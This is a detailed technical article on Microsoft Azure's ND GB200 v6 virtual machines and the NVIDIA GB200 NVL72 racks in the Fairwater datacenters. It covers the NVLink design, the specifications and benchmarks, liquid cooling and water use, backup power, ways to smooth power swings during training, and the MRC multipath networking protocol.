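# Azure ND GB200 v6 and the NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 racks in Microsoft's Fairwater datacenters

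## The rack and the virtual machines made from it

ND GB200 v6 is a series of virtual machines that Microsoft rents out through Azure, its cloud computing service. A virtual machine (VM) is a portion of a physical computer that the customer can use like a separate computer. Each ND GB200 v6 VM has four graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Microsoft creates these VMs by dividing up a much larger machine, the GB200 NVL72 from the chip designer NVIDIA, which is a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs that share one fast internal network. The same type of rack fills Microsoft's Fairwater datacenters in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft names OpenAI among the users of its GB200 clusters.

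Microsoft opened the series to selected partners in a private preview on 19 November 2024 (Vegas, *Microsoft adopts NVIDIA Blackwell to power the next frontier of AI supercomputing*, 2024) and made it generally available on 18 March 2025 (Vegas, *Accelerating the Intelligence Age with Azure AI Infrastructure*, 2025).

### From superchip to rack

The largest language models do not fit on one GPU. A trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, take up 500 gigabytes even at four bits each. A Blackwell GPU, the type in this rack, has 192 gigabytes of memory, and part of that has to hold the key-value cache, a running store of every conversation in progress. Engineers therefore split the model across several GPUs, which have to exchange intermediate results many times for every token (a word or a fragment of one) they produce. A GPU does no work while it waits for data, so NVIDIA designed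 the rack around the need for connections fast enough to keep all the GPUs busy.

The smallest building block is the GB200 superchip, a module with one Grace CPU (a general-purpose processor) and two Blackwell GPUs. A link of 900 gigabytes per second joins the CPU to the GPUs and lets software treat their separate memories as one. Two superchips make a compute tray, a flat server with four GPUs and two CPUs. Microsoft builds its own version of this server. Each ND GB200 v6 VM has all four GPUs in one server. A rack holds 18 servers, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

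NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection between GPUs, links the GPUs in the rack's eighteen servers through nine separate trays that hold only NVLink switches. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the wiring of the newer GB300 version, which has the same layout. Each switch tray has two switch chips, and each GPU has eighteen NVLink ports, one to each switch chip, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. NVIDIA's port count is consistent with this wiring. It gives 144 ports for a switch tray, so nine trays have 1,296, exactly enough for 72 GPUs with eighteen ports each. At 100 gigabytes per second for each port, a GPU gets 1.8 terabytes per second.

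Engineers call a group of GPUs joined in this way an NVLink domain, and the network inside it the scale-up network. To communicate beyond the rack, the GPUs use a slower scale-out network, which in ND GB200 v6 is InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. NVLink's 1.8 terabytes per second counts traffic in both directions, so a GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* also lists the GPU's InfiniBand card at 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second, so a GPU can send data 18 times as fast within its rack as to another rack.

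### What 72 GPUs in one domain can do

Before these racks, the usual unit was a server with eight GPUs, and such servers are still widely used. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes training on a cluster of them with newer B300 GPUs. Once a group of cooperating GPUs is larger than eight, some of its traffic has to leave NVLink for the slower network. In a GB200 rack, a group of up to 72 GPUs can communicate entirely over NVLink.

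Mixture-of-experts models gain the most. Each layer of these models contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more GPUs leaves each GPU with fewer parameters to store, so it has enough memory to process more conversations at once. Tokens then have to travel to their experts and back in every layer, but this adds little delay over NVLink.

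In *FastAFD*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on one GB200 NVL72 rack, without saying whose it was. They ran three open mixture-of-experts models, first with the experts on a single four-GPU server, the size of one Azure VM, and then with the experts spread over 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs. The best spread raised output per GPU by 22 to 114 percent, depending on the model and prompt length. The largest gains came with Qwen3.5, the biggest of the three at 397 billion parameters, as one would expect if memory is the bottleneck. Output per GPU peaked at 16 or 32 GPUs in every case, so the rack was larger than the ideal group for these models.

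NVIDIA advertises a much larger gain, thirtyfold over its previous H100 generation, for running a model of 1.8 trillion parameters. That figure is a projection that combines the effects of the bigger NVLink domain, a faster GPU and a more compact number format. *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, came closer to isolating the rack's effect. It compared one model running on Blackwell GPUs in a GB200 rack and in ordinary eight-GPU servers. The rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU when each user received 125 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis attributes this to spreading the model's experts across up to 32 GPUs in the rack, compared with only eight in the servers. The 4.4 figure is a maximum at one chosen speed, and SemiAnalysis places the rack's advantage between 75 and 200 tokens per second for each user.

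All of this depends on how software places work on the GPUs. When NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model on GB200 racks, the scheduling software did not at first account for which GPUs shared a rack. Groups of experts could be split across two racks without any warning, which sent their traffic over InfiniBand. The engineers changed the software to read an identifier shared by all GPUs in one NVLink domain and place each group accordingly. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that this raised overall throughput by 20 percent. A customer who rents a handful of ND GB200 v6 VMs also needs to know whether they share a rack.

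Not every large model needs the whole rack. A Microsoft employee who posts as xiaoranli (2026) served DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the larger open models, from a single four-GPU server like this VM. They reported up to 2.5 times lower delay per user than on comparable configurations of H200 GPUs, the last version of the previous generation.

Dividing the rack into eighteen VMs also limits the damage from a fault. *Breaking the Million-Token Barrier* (Fellows, 2025), a report for the analyst firm Signal65 on the GB300 version, cites Microsoft's engineers as saying that if one VM fails, the other 68 GPUs keep running. This protects separate jobs on the other VMs, but a single model spread over all 72 GPUs would still lose the part on the failed VM.

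### The specification, and how to read it

Microsoft offers the VM in one size only, under the name Standard_ND128isr_NDR_GB200_v6. Multiplying its figures by eighteen gives the rack.

| | One GPU | One VM | One rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1 | 4 | 72 |
| Virtual CPUs | – | 128 | 2,304 |
| CPU memory | – | 900 GB | 16.2 TB |
| GPU memory | 192 GB | 768 GB | 13.8 TB |
| NVLink (both directions) | 1.8 TB/s | 7.2 TB/s | 130 TB/s |
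| InfiniBand | 400 Gb/s | 1.6 Tb/s | 28.8 Tb/s |

Each VM also has four local solid-state drives totaling 16 terabytes and an ordinary Ethernet connection of 160 gigabits per second. The two Grace CPUs have 144 cores in total, and the customer gets 128 of them; Azure presumably keeps the rest for its own management software. Azure cannot move a running VM of this type to another server.

Published totals for GPU memory differ slightly because Microsoft and NVIDIA count it differently. Microsoft gets 13.5 terabytes by dividing the table's 13,824 gigabytes by 1,024 instead of 1,000. NVIDIA lists 13.4 terabytes because it counts only the 186 gigabytes per GPU that software can use.

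The bandwidth errors are more serious. Microsoft's specification page for the VM lists the InfiniBand connections as "4× 400 GB/s", which means gigabytes rather than gigabits and overstates the bandwidth eightfold. The same page gives the correct rack total of 28.8 terabits per second (72 × 400 gigabits), and Vegas's general availability announcement uses gigabits throughout.

Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, on the Wisconsin site, and *Infinite scale* (2025), on Atlanta, make the opposite mistake with NVLink. Both give the GPU-to-GPU bandwidth of a single GPU, 1.8 terabytes per second, as the figure for a whole rack. A rack has 72 GPUs, so its total is 129.6 terabytes per second, which Microsoft and NVIDIA round to 130 elsewhere.

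Microsoft says the rack can reach up to 1.4 exaflops, or 1.4 billion billion operations per second, in FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. NVIDIA's table lists two FP4 values, 1,440 and 720 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop). Microsoft's figure matches the higher one, which assumes sparsity, though Microsoft does not mention this. If a developer has forced half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern, the hardware can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time, and NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as if the GPU had done them. Without such pruning, the maximum is 720 petaflops, or 10 per GPU, which is also the rate SemiAnalysis lists without sparsity.

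### What the benchmarks measured

Azure's engineers published tests of the individual components in *Unpacking the Performance of Microsoft Azure ND GB200 v6 Virtual Machines* (Affaticati, 2025) the day before general availability. The paper lists a peak of 4,856 teraflops per GPU in the eight-bit format FP8 for matrix multiplication, which takes up more than 60 percent of the time in AI work. With random matrices and a long warm-up, the GPU sustained 2,744 teraflops, 57 percent of that peak and about double what the H100 sustains. Memory bandwidth reached 7.35 terabytes per second, about 92 percent of the theoretical maximum. Data moved between CPU and GPU nearly four times as fast as in Azure's H100 machines. NVLink reached about 680 gigabytes per second among the four GPUs of one VM, against a nominal 900 in each direction. The tests did not cover traffic between VMs, the rack's distinguishing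 feature.

Two weeks later, Microsoft reported that one rack produced 865,000 tokens per second with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Microsoft has repeated this number more often than any other, and says it is nine times the output of a rack of its H100 machines. The Wisconsin post presents it as the output of a rack that operates as "a single, giant accelerator".

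As Affaticati explains in *Azure’s ND GB200 v6 Delivers Record Performance for Inference Workloads* (2025), the team ran Llama 2 70B in parallel on the eighteen VMs of one rack. Each VM averaged 48,088 tokens per second. The headline figure is the sum of the eighteen separate results, 865,584 tokens per second, and the NVLink connections between the VMs played no part in it. The GPUs within each VM also appear to have worked separately, since the published commands for repeating the test prepare the model for one GPU, without splitting it. At four bits per parameter the model takes up about 35 gigabytes, so a complete copy easily fits on each GPU. In effect the benchmark measured 72 Blackwell GPUs working side by side, at 12,022 tokens per second each. This is useful to anyone who wants to run a mid-sized model cheaply, and a customer with a single VM can expect the same rate per GPU, but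 the result doesn't show how well the rack works as one machine.

The ninefold gain per rack comes from faster GPUs and more of them. Affaticati's baseline is an eight-GPU H100 server with 3,066 tokens per second per GPU. The newer GPU is 3.9 times as fast, partly because it uses FP4, which the H100 does not support. Fellows gives the older rack 32 GPUs and about 98,000 tokens per second, so the new rack has 2.25 times as many GPUs. Multiplying 3.9 by 2.25 gives a little under nine.

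Both the rack result and its baseline come from the "offline" scenario of MLPerf, the industry-standard AI benchmarks. The tester submits all prompts at once, so the system can process them in whatever order is fastest. When Azure later ran the same scenario on the successor machine, the median delay was about 38 minutes. Speeds are lower in an interactive service, where users are waiting for answers. Azure's rack figure was "unverified", meaning MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, had not reviewed it.

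A reviewed result for one VM followed in September 2025. Fellows (2025), in *Verified Leadership*, reports 52,061.6 tokens per second on Llama 2 70B, or 13,015 per GPU, 8 percent more than in March on the same hardware. The accompanying figure of about 937,000 tokens per second for a full rack was calculated by multiplying the single-VM speed. Gitau, who published the result for Azure, writes only that the single-VM speed "would correspond to" that figure. On the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, the VM reached 847 tokens per second.

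*Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) describes a training run of Llama 3.1 405B that does depend on NVLink across the rack. The run used 8,192 GPUs, 64 in each of 128 racks, and reached the required quality in 7.07 minutes, which NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* calls the fastest time for this benchmark. The team split individual layers of the model across several GPUs. Each GPU had to wait for the others' results before starting the next layer, so the team kept this traffic on NVLink. Traffic that could overlap with computation went between racks. The GPUs spent only about 20 milliseconds of each 1.27-second training step waiting for the network between racks. That network was Fairwater's Ethernet, whereas the ND GB200 v6 VMs use InfiniBand.

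### The successor, ND GB300 v6

Azure has since added ND GB300 v6, which also has four GPUs to a VM and eighteen VMs to a rack. Microsoft lists 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU, 50 percent more than before, and 800 gigabits per second of InfiniBand per GPU, twice as much as before. NVLink stays at 1.8 terabytes per second. NVIDIA gives the rack's peak FP4 performance as 1,080 petaflops without sparsity, up from 720, and 1,440 with sparsity, the same as for the GB200 rack. Microsoft describes the 1,440 as 1.5 times ND GB200 v6, but that ratio applies only to the figures without sparsity. In November 2025, *Breaking the Million-Token Barrier* (Gitau and Affaticati, 2025) reported 1.1 million tokens per second for a rack on Llama 2 70B, again the sum of eighteen separate VM runs and again unverified. It gave the improvement as 27 percent over the 865,000 from March. The improvement is about 17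 percent over the reviewed single-VM result from September, and the new GPUs have a power limit of 1,400 watts, up from 1,200.

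## Cooling and powering the racks

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat, so a rack needs about as much cooling capacity as electrical power. In Atlanta, Microsoft lists about 140 kilowatts per rack and 1,360 kilowatts per row. That is about 1.9 kilowatts for each of a rack's 72 GPUs. The GPU itself uses up to 1.2 kilowatts, and the rest goes to its share of the CPUs, switches, network cards and fans. A row has enough power for nine racks running at the full 140 kilowatts, but not quite enough for ten.

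The 140 kilowatts is probably a planning limit rather than what a GB200 rack draws. Waqar (2025), in *Reimagining AI at scale*, puts the newer GB300 rack at up to 136 kilowatts, about 20 percent above its predecessor's load. That would put a GB200 rack at roughly 113 kilowatts, but Fairwater has to accommodate both types.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

Air cannot carry heat away fast enough from chips this powerful. *Flexible Cooling for AI Growth* (Bianchini, Solomon and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's account of its cooling plans, puts the practical limit of air cooling at about one kilowatt per chip. In a GB200 rack, liquid instead flows through cold plates, metal blocks that sit directly on the GPUs and CPUs. Pipes carry the warmed liquid to a heat exchanger. In the usual arrangement, as NVIDIA describes it, the heat passes there into a second loop, which belongs to the building.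 In Wisconsin, the building's loop runs out to cooling fins on both sides of the datacenter, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, blow the heat into the air. Both Fairwater sites also have very large chiller plants, which cool the water by refrigeration. Microsoft's descriptions don't explain how cooling is divided between the fans and chillers.

Warming one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4.2 kilojoules. If the water cooling the rack warms by 10 °C on its way through (a figure chosen for illustration), each kilogram carries away 42 kilojoules, so removing 140 kilowatts of heat takes about 3.3 kilograms per second, or 200 liters a minute. Air warming by the same amount would have to flow at nearly 12 cubic meters per second, about 3,500 times the volume of water.

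Real racks use less water, and the water gets warmer. The server maker QCT (2025) specifies up to 130 liters a minute for a GB200 NVL72, with water entering at no more than 45 °C and leaving at no more than 65 °C. Fans cool the drives and network cards, so some heat leaves by air. For GB300 servers, Bianchini and colleagues say liquid removes 90 percent of the heat and air removes 10 percent. If the split is the same for the GB200 rack, the liquid carries 126 kilowatts and warms by about 14 °C at QCT's maximum flow.

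Water at 45 °C is hotter than the outdoor air almost anywhere, and NVIDIA argues that cooling with water this warm can reduce or eliminate the need for chillers in many climates. Yet Microsoft describes the Wisconsin chiller plant as the second largest water-cooled one in the world. One likely reason is that air-cooled servers need a supply at around 30 °C. Where a single water loop serves all the equipment, the GPUs get colder water than they need. Bianchini and colleagues describe this waste but don't say whether it occurs at Fairwater. Microsoft plans separate loops for datacenters opening from 2028, and expects them to cut the ratio of total power to power used for computing by up to 10 percent.

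### Liquid cooling in older datacenters

Most of Microsoft's older datacenters were designed for air cooling. To install liquid-cooled racks there, Microsoft places a heat exchanger unit beside them. Pumps circulate a mixture of water and glycol between the racks' cold plates and the unit's core, and fans blow room air through the core to remove the heat. Microsoft showed an early GB200 rack next to one of these units, as the hardware publication ServeTheHome reported.

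The unit lets Microsoft add AI racks quickly, without rebuilding the datacenter. But it releases the heat into the room, and the building's air cooling still has to remove up to 136 kilowatts for every GB300 rack. *Next Generation HXU* (andy_reg, 2025), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, presents a newer version that can handle more than 240 kilowatts per rack and is still only two floor tiles wide. At Fairwater, the liquid carries most of the heat directly out of the building, so Microsoft can pack whole rows of these racks together.

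### How much water the sites use

A closed loop needs water mainly for its first fill. Microsoft compares the fill in Atlanta to what 20 homes use in a year, and designed the system to keep the same water for at least six years. A comparison in The Daily Reporter (2026) implies that a home uses about 340 gallons a day, which would put the fill at around 2.5 million gallons.

In Wisconsin, the loop cools over 90 percent of capacity. Outdoor air cools the remaining servers, supplemented by water on the hottest days. According to The Daily Reporter, Microsoft expects the completed site to use 8.44 million gallons of water a year and return about 6 million of them to the municipal system. The total annual use is about that of 70 homes, which is little for an industrial site of this size.

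Urban Milwaukee cites state figures, based on Microsoft's reports, that put the site's water demand at roughly 15,000 gallons on an average day and 468,000 on the hottest days. A water utility has to size its pipes and pumps for the higher figure, which is about 31 times the average. The city of Racine released its own projections of the site's water use only after an environmental group sued.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that its new AI datacenters need no more water for cooling than "what a single restaurant would use" (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says its AI data centers consume less water*). Critics respond that this doesn't address water use at the company's more than 500 existing datacenters (Uko, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says new AI data centers use as little water annually*). Microsoft estimates that the new design saves 91 million liters (24 million gallons)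 of water a year at each datacenter in Mount Pleasant, according to WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network.

The restaurant comparison also leaves out the water that power plants use. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) cites an estimate that generating electricity for US datacenters consumed 211 billion gallons in 2023, more than eleven times the 17 to 19 billion that datacenters consume directly each year. Cooling without evaporation can increase this indirect use, because chillers and fans run on electricity.

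Construction also uses water. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports that Microsoft's Atlanta datacenter is on a campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, owned by the developer QTS. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the campus had used 29 million gallons before the county billed for them, and that neighbors had complained of low water pressure. Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026) attributes the missing bills to a changeover to smart meters. It puts QTS's use below 1 percent of the county's water production and denies any effect on household pressure. According to The Citizen's *Behind Fayette's QTS Water Controversy*, the construction uses included concrete, dust control, truck washing, and filling and testing the cooling systems. Construction could continue for another three to five years. QTS promises that the finished campus will use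 no water for cooling. These accounts cover the whole campus and don't give Microsoft's share.

### Atlanta's GPUs have no backup power

In Atlanta, Microsoft powers the GPUs without an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), diesel generators or dual power feeds. Datacenters normally use UPS batteries to take over at once when the grid fails and keep servers running until the generators start. Many also give each server a second power feed in case one fails. Microsoft chose the Atlanta site for its reliable grid supply, and says that leaving out the backup equipment lowers costs and gets the datacenter into service sooner.

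Microsoft sums up the design as "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means having power 99.99 percent of the time, which allows 53 minutes of outage a year, while three nines means 99.9 percent, which allows 8.8 hours. Microsoft expects the grid alone to provide the higher reliability at the price of the lower. It says the site "is capable of achieving" this, which is an expectation rather than a record of past outages.

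If the grid did fail, the GPUs would stop and lose everything in their memory. Teams that train large models therefore regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, to permanent storage. After an outage, they would reload the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. If they saved a checkpoint every hour, a failure would lose half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. Ten one-minute outages would delay training much more than a single ten-minute outage, though both count the same toward availability. Losing power in just one row could also stop the whole run, since every training step needs results from all the GPUs. A chatbot service is less able to tolerate outages, because its users are waiting, and would need spare capacity at another site.

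Microsoft's statement covers only "the GPU fleet", so storage and other equipment in Atlanta may still have backup power. In a review for Georgia's environmental regulator, Lagunas (2024) lists 207 emergency diesel generators already permitted for seven QTS buildings on the campus and recommends approving 28 more. Lagunas doesn't specify which buildings, if any, are Microsoft's.

The Wisconsin site appears to differ from the Atlanta one. *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, a site profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI datacenters, reports that backup generators at the first building looked complete in a satellite image from September 2025. It is not known whether the generators supply the GPUs or only other equipment.

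### Why training makes power demand swing

A datacenter that relies on the grid must also draw power in a way the grid can handle, which is difficult during large training runs. In each training step, every GPU computes on its own share of the data and then exchanges results with the others. Computing takes close to the GPU's maximum power, while exchanging results can take little more than idling. All the GPUs switch between the two at nearly the same moment, so their power swings add up instead of averaging out. If 100,000 GPUs each drop by one kilowatt, demand falls by 100 megawatts, then climbs back moments later. Answering users' requests does not produce this pattern, according to the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

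Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA measured these swings in a large training job on H100 racks (*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, 2025). Most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Each step of the Llama 3.1 405B benchmark run at Fairwater took 1.27 seconds, or about 0.8 cycles per second, which is within that range. But its GPUs spent little of each step waiting for the network between racks, so the dips in power may have been shallow.

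The rhythm matters because power grids have natural frequencies. Long transmission lines can oscillate at less than one cycle per second, and neighboring generators can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5 cycles per second. A load that pulses at one of these frequencies can build up the oscillation, as well-timed pushes do with a swing. At about 7 cycles per second and above, a pulsing load can twist the shafts of power plant turbines repeatedly until they crack. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation that stopped only when the plant was disconnected. The disturbance was about 200 megawatts at its source, and Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could produce a larger one.

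### Three ways to smooth the load

Microsoft says it developed three remedies with its partners: filler work for idle GPUs, power limits that the GPUs enforce themselves, and on-site energy storage. The joint paper reports tests or simulations of a version of each.

The filler program, Firefly, monitors how busy each GPU is and starts multiplying matrices whenever activity drops. It can hold power at the GPU's maximum, and it slowed training by less than 5 percent. But the extra multiplications serve only to use electricity, and monitoring the GPUs every millisecond ties up CPU cores. If Firefly crashes, it can also crash the training job. In a rented VM, the customer has direct control of the GPUs, so the cloud provider can't run Firefly without the customer's cooperation.

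GB200 GPUs have a hardware power-smoothing feature that the cloud provider can set from outside the VM. It limits how fast power can rise or fall and sets a power floor that the GPU maintains even when it has little to do. After the work ends, the GPU stays at the floor for a set time, then powers down gradually. Choukse and colleagues ran the feature on GB200 hardware with an artificial load and a floor at 65 percent of maximum power. They then simulated a floor of 90 percent, the highest available, on the power trace from the H100 job, which increased energy use by 10.5 percent.

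Even this hardware feature may not satisfy every utility, because power can still vary by 20 percent, from the 90 percent floor to brief peaks of 110 percent. If a utility allows a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts, the feature alone cannot keep it within that limit.

The feature also wears out with use, and a counter on the GPU tracks the wear. Choukse and colleagues call the expected lifetime reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years of service. But Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the lifetime of the smoothing features in "some newer NVIDIA racks" at one to two years, depending on use. It also describes a filler program that Oracle uses in its cloud.

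Energy storage avoids the waste. It charges while the GPUs exchange results and discharges while they compute, so the power drawn from the grid stays close to the average. Choukse and colleagues favor putting the storage in the rack, which already holds the equipment that converts the grid's alternating current to direct current, but they only simulated this option. *EasyRider* (2026), a later project at Stanford, built a working version that combines storage with filtering, though the prototype handled only 10 kilowatts, a fourteenth of a Fairwater rack's rating.

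The joint paper rates the options as follows:

| | Wasted energy | Cost | Ability to meet the strictest grid limits | Dependence on the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler work | High | Medium | High | High |
| GPU power limits | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Storage in the rack | Low | High | High | Low |

Choukse and colleagues recommend combining them. Storage would absorb the swings within each training step, and the GPUs' own limits would handle the start and end of a job, when the change in power is too large for any storage of reasonable size. They also want a monitoring system that can throttle the GPUs, or as a last resort disconnect them, if a dangerous frequency still builds up. Microsoft has since credited this work with reducing power overshoot by 40 percent, a figure that is not in the paper's text. It has not said how much storage Atlanta has or how it combines the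 three remedies there. NVIDIA says it has built energy storage into the newer GB300 rack, along with power caps and a mode in which idle GPUs deliberately burn power.

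## Connecting racks into one cluster

Microsoft uses the GB200 NVL72 rack both for the ND GB200 v6 VMs it rents out and for Fairwater, but it connects the racks differently. The rented VMs have 400 gigabits per second of InfiniBand for each GPU, while Fairwater has 800 gigabits per second of Ethernet for each GPU. A Fairwater GPU can send 100 gigabytes per second to another rack, which is twice as much as a GPU in a rented VM but only a ninth of what it can send over NVLink. Training speeds measured at Fairwater therefore don't carry over directly to a large cluster of ND GB200 v6 VMs.

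Microsoft's first description of the Wisconsin site did not make clear which type of network connects its racks. In September 2025, the company wrote that Azure connects racks with "both InfiniBand and Ethernet fabrics" at 800 gigabits per second. That passage covers GB200 and GB300 racks worldwide, and the mention of InfiniBand is consistent with the ND GB300 v6 VMs, whose InfiniBand runs at that speed. Two months later, Microsoft mentioned only Ethernet for the Atlanta site. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the two sites have the same architecture.

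Microsoft chose Ethernet to keep costs down and avoid depending on one supplier. Its switches run SONiC, an open-source operating system that it created.

### Two floors for shorter cables

The racks at Fairwater stand on two floors, and cables connect them to racks above or below as well as to their neighbors. If the racks would fill one square floor, splitting them between two square floors would halve the area of each floor. Its sides would be 29 percent shorter, and so would the longest horizontal cable runs.

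Light covers about 200 meters of fiber in a microsecond, so removing 50 meters of cable saves a quarter of a microsecond. For comparison, *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) reports 6.5 microseconds for a tiny message that passed through three switches on a GB200 cluster. The saving is modest, but it recurs with every exchange the GPUs must wait for. Microsoft also expects shorter cables to be cheaper and more reliable. But its engineers had to support the weight of a second story full of racks and find routes for the cables and coolant pipes.

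### Two tiers of switches for more than 100,000 GPUs

No switch has enough ports for 100,000 GPUs, so engineers arrange switches in tiers. Each lower-tier switch connects half its ports to the GPUs' network cards and half to the tier above. This provides equal bandwidth in both directions, so any GPU can communicate with any other at full speed.

The fastest Ethernet switches that Araujo and colleagues considered handle 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports of 800 gigabits. With 32 ports facing down and 32 facing up, two tiers can connect 64 × 32 = 2,048 GPUs. A third tier multiplies this by 32, to 65,536, which is still too few.

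Splitting each 800-gigabit connection into eight of 100 gigabits gives the same switch 512 ports. A lower-tier switch uses 256 of them to connect to GPUs and 256 to connect to upper-tier switches. An upper-tier switch can connect to 512 lower-tier switches, so two tiers are enough for 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs. Such a network gives each GPU only 100 gigabits per second, so the engineers build eight of them in parallel, called planes, and connect every network card to all eight.

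| | Unsplit ports, three tiers | Split ports, two tiers, eight planes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of GPUs | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Switches needed | 5,120 | 6,144 |
| Switches on the longest path | 5 | 3 |
| Bandwidth a server loses when one link between switches fails | 3% | 0.4% |

The number of ports determines the switch counts. Per GPU, the split design needs three-fifths as many switches, and Araujo and colleagues also calculate that it needs two-thirds as many optical components.

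Fairwater has this kind of network. *How SONiC Powers the World's Largest AI Infrastructure* (Lu and Mahajan, 2026) describes switches with 512 neighbors and eight planes for each network card, and puts the maximum at 512,000 GPUs. *Innovating Network Protocol Stacks for Scalable AI Infrastructure* (Filsfils and Lu, 2026) gives the exact figure as 524,288. This is four times 131,072, probably because the network is also "multi-rail", meaning that each of the four GPUs in a server is on a separate network, or rail, with the GPUs in the same position in other servers. To reach a GPU on another rail, a GPU would first pass its data over NVLink to a neighbor on that rail. Microsoft can run a much smaller cluster than the design's maximum.

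Splitting the ports into 100-gigabit links makes each link easier to overload than an 800-gigabit one, and a transfer that follows a single path can use only an eighth of the network card's bandwidth.

### How MRC moves data

OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) presents a protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) as a solution. OpenAI developed it with Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Intel, and the partners published the specification in May 2026. MRC extends RoCE, an older protocol that lets a network card write data directly into another machine's memory over Ethernet. RoCE normally sends all the packets of a connection along one path. Web traffic consists of thousands of small, independent transfers that naturally spread across the network's links, but in AI training a few very large transfers start at the same moment, and several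 can end up on the same link while other links stay empty.

With MRC, the sending card spreads each transfer over many paths. When a connection opens, the card typically chooses 128 to 256 paths, divided equally among the planes. It then sends each packet along a different path, a technique called packet spraying.

Packets that take different paths can arrive out of order. Under RoCE, a gap in the sequence makes the sender resend everything from the missing packet onward. An MRC packet includes the memory address where its data belongs, so the receiving card can write the data there immediately, whatever the order. The card also reports which packets have arrived, and the sender resends only the missing ones. The receiver limits how far ahead the sender can run, which keeps the records on both sides small (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026, *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport*).

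A switch marks some packets when a queue builds up inside it. The receiver returns the mark and the packet's path to the sender, which avoids that path for a while. Switches don't mark packets on the final link to the receiver. All paths within a plane end at that link, so choosing another path would not help.

The final link becomes congested when many GPUs send to the same destination at once. Normally, a switch with a full queue discards packets, and the sender detects the loss only after a delay. With MRC, the switch can instead trim a packet by discarding its data and forwarding the header ahead of other traffic. The receiver uses the header to identify which packet to request again.

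Trimming also helps distinguish congestion from a broken link. If not even a packet's header arrives, the sending card stops using the packet's path and switches to a spare in the same plane. The loss may have been a chance error, so the card probes the retired path and restores it once enough probes get through. MRC can detect and bypass a failed path within a few tens of microseconds. According to OpenAI, a conventional network can take seconds or tens of seconds to stabilize after a failure.

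In a conventional network, the switches calculate the routes and recalculate them when something breaks. Araujo and colleagues turned this off, because two systems rerouting the same traffic would interfere with each other. They use SRv6, in which the sender writes the route into the packet's destination address as a list of switch identifiers. Each switch removes its own identifier and looks up the next one in a table that generally doesn't change after installation. In an example from *SRv6 for AI Backend Network* (Wu and Dosi, 2025), the network card moves traffic from a failing upper-tier switch to another one by changing one identifier from d001 to d002.

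Fixed routes also make faults easier to locate. Clustermapper, a monitoring program, sends test packets from each server to a switch and back. Together, the servers test every link once a millisecond. If packets return from the lower-tier switch but not from the upper-tier one, the fault lies between the two.

Microsoft seems to have kept some conventional routing in Fairwater. Lu and Mahajan list improvements to BGP, a standard protocol for calculating routes, among the work that made the network operable. Filsfils and Lu say the fixed routes don't depend on any routing protocol and can coexist with traditional traffic, so BGP probably handles only the traffic that doesn't use MRC.

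### MRC in large training jobs

OpenAI says that MRC runs on all of its largest GB200 supercomputers, including those at Fairwater and at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, and NVIDIA also names both sites. Mark Handley, a network engineer at OpenAI, said in Fierce Network's *OpenAI just open-sourced its data center networking technology* that MRC had been in operation for at least six months by May 2026.

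Most of the published evidence comes from Araujo and colleagues, who work for the companies that built MRC. They report on four clusters, labeled A to D. Clusters A and B have GB200 GPUs, with four planes in A and eight in B. The paper doesn't give the location of either, so its results can't be attributed to Fairwater, even though Fairwater also has eight planes.

During a 50,000-GPU training job on cluster A, a transceiver, which converts electrical signals to light and back, malfunctioned on a lower-tier switch. It carried four links, three of them to servers in the job, and the links dropped out repeatedly for about a minute. The job lost about 25 percent of its throughput during that time because all the GPUs have to wait for the slowest. It then returned to full speed without operators having to remove any servers. Before MRC, according to OpenAI, losing a link between a network card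 and its switch would have ended the job.

Losing 15 seconds of work on 50,000 GPUs wastes about 210 GPU-hours. If the job had crashed and lost half an hour of work, the average with hourly checkpoints, it would have wasted 25,000 GPU-hours plus the time to restart.

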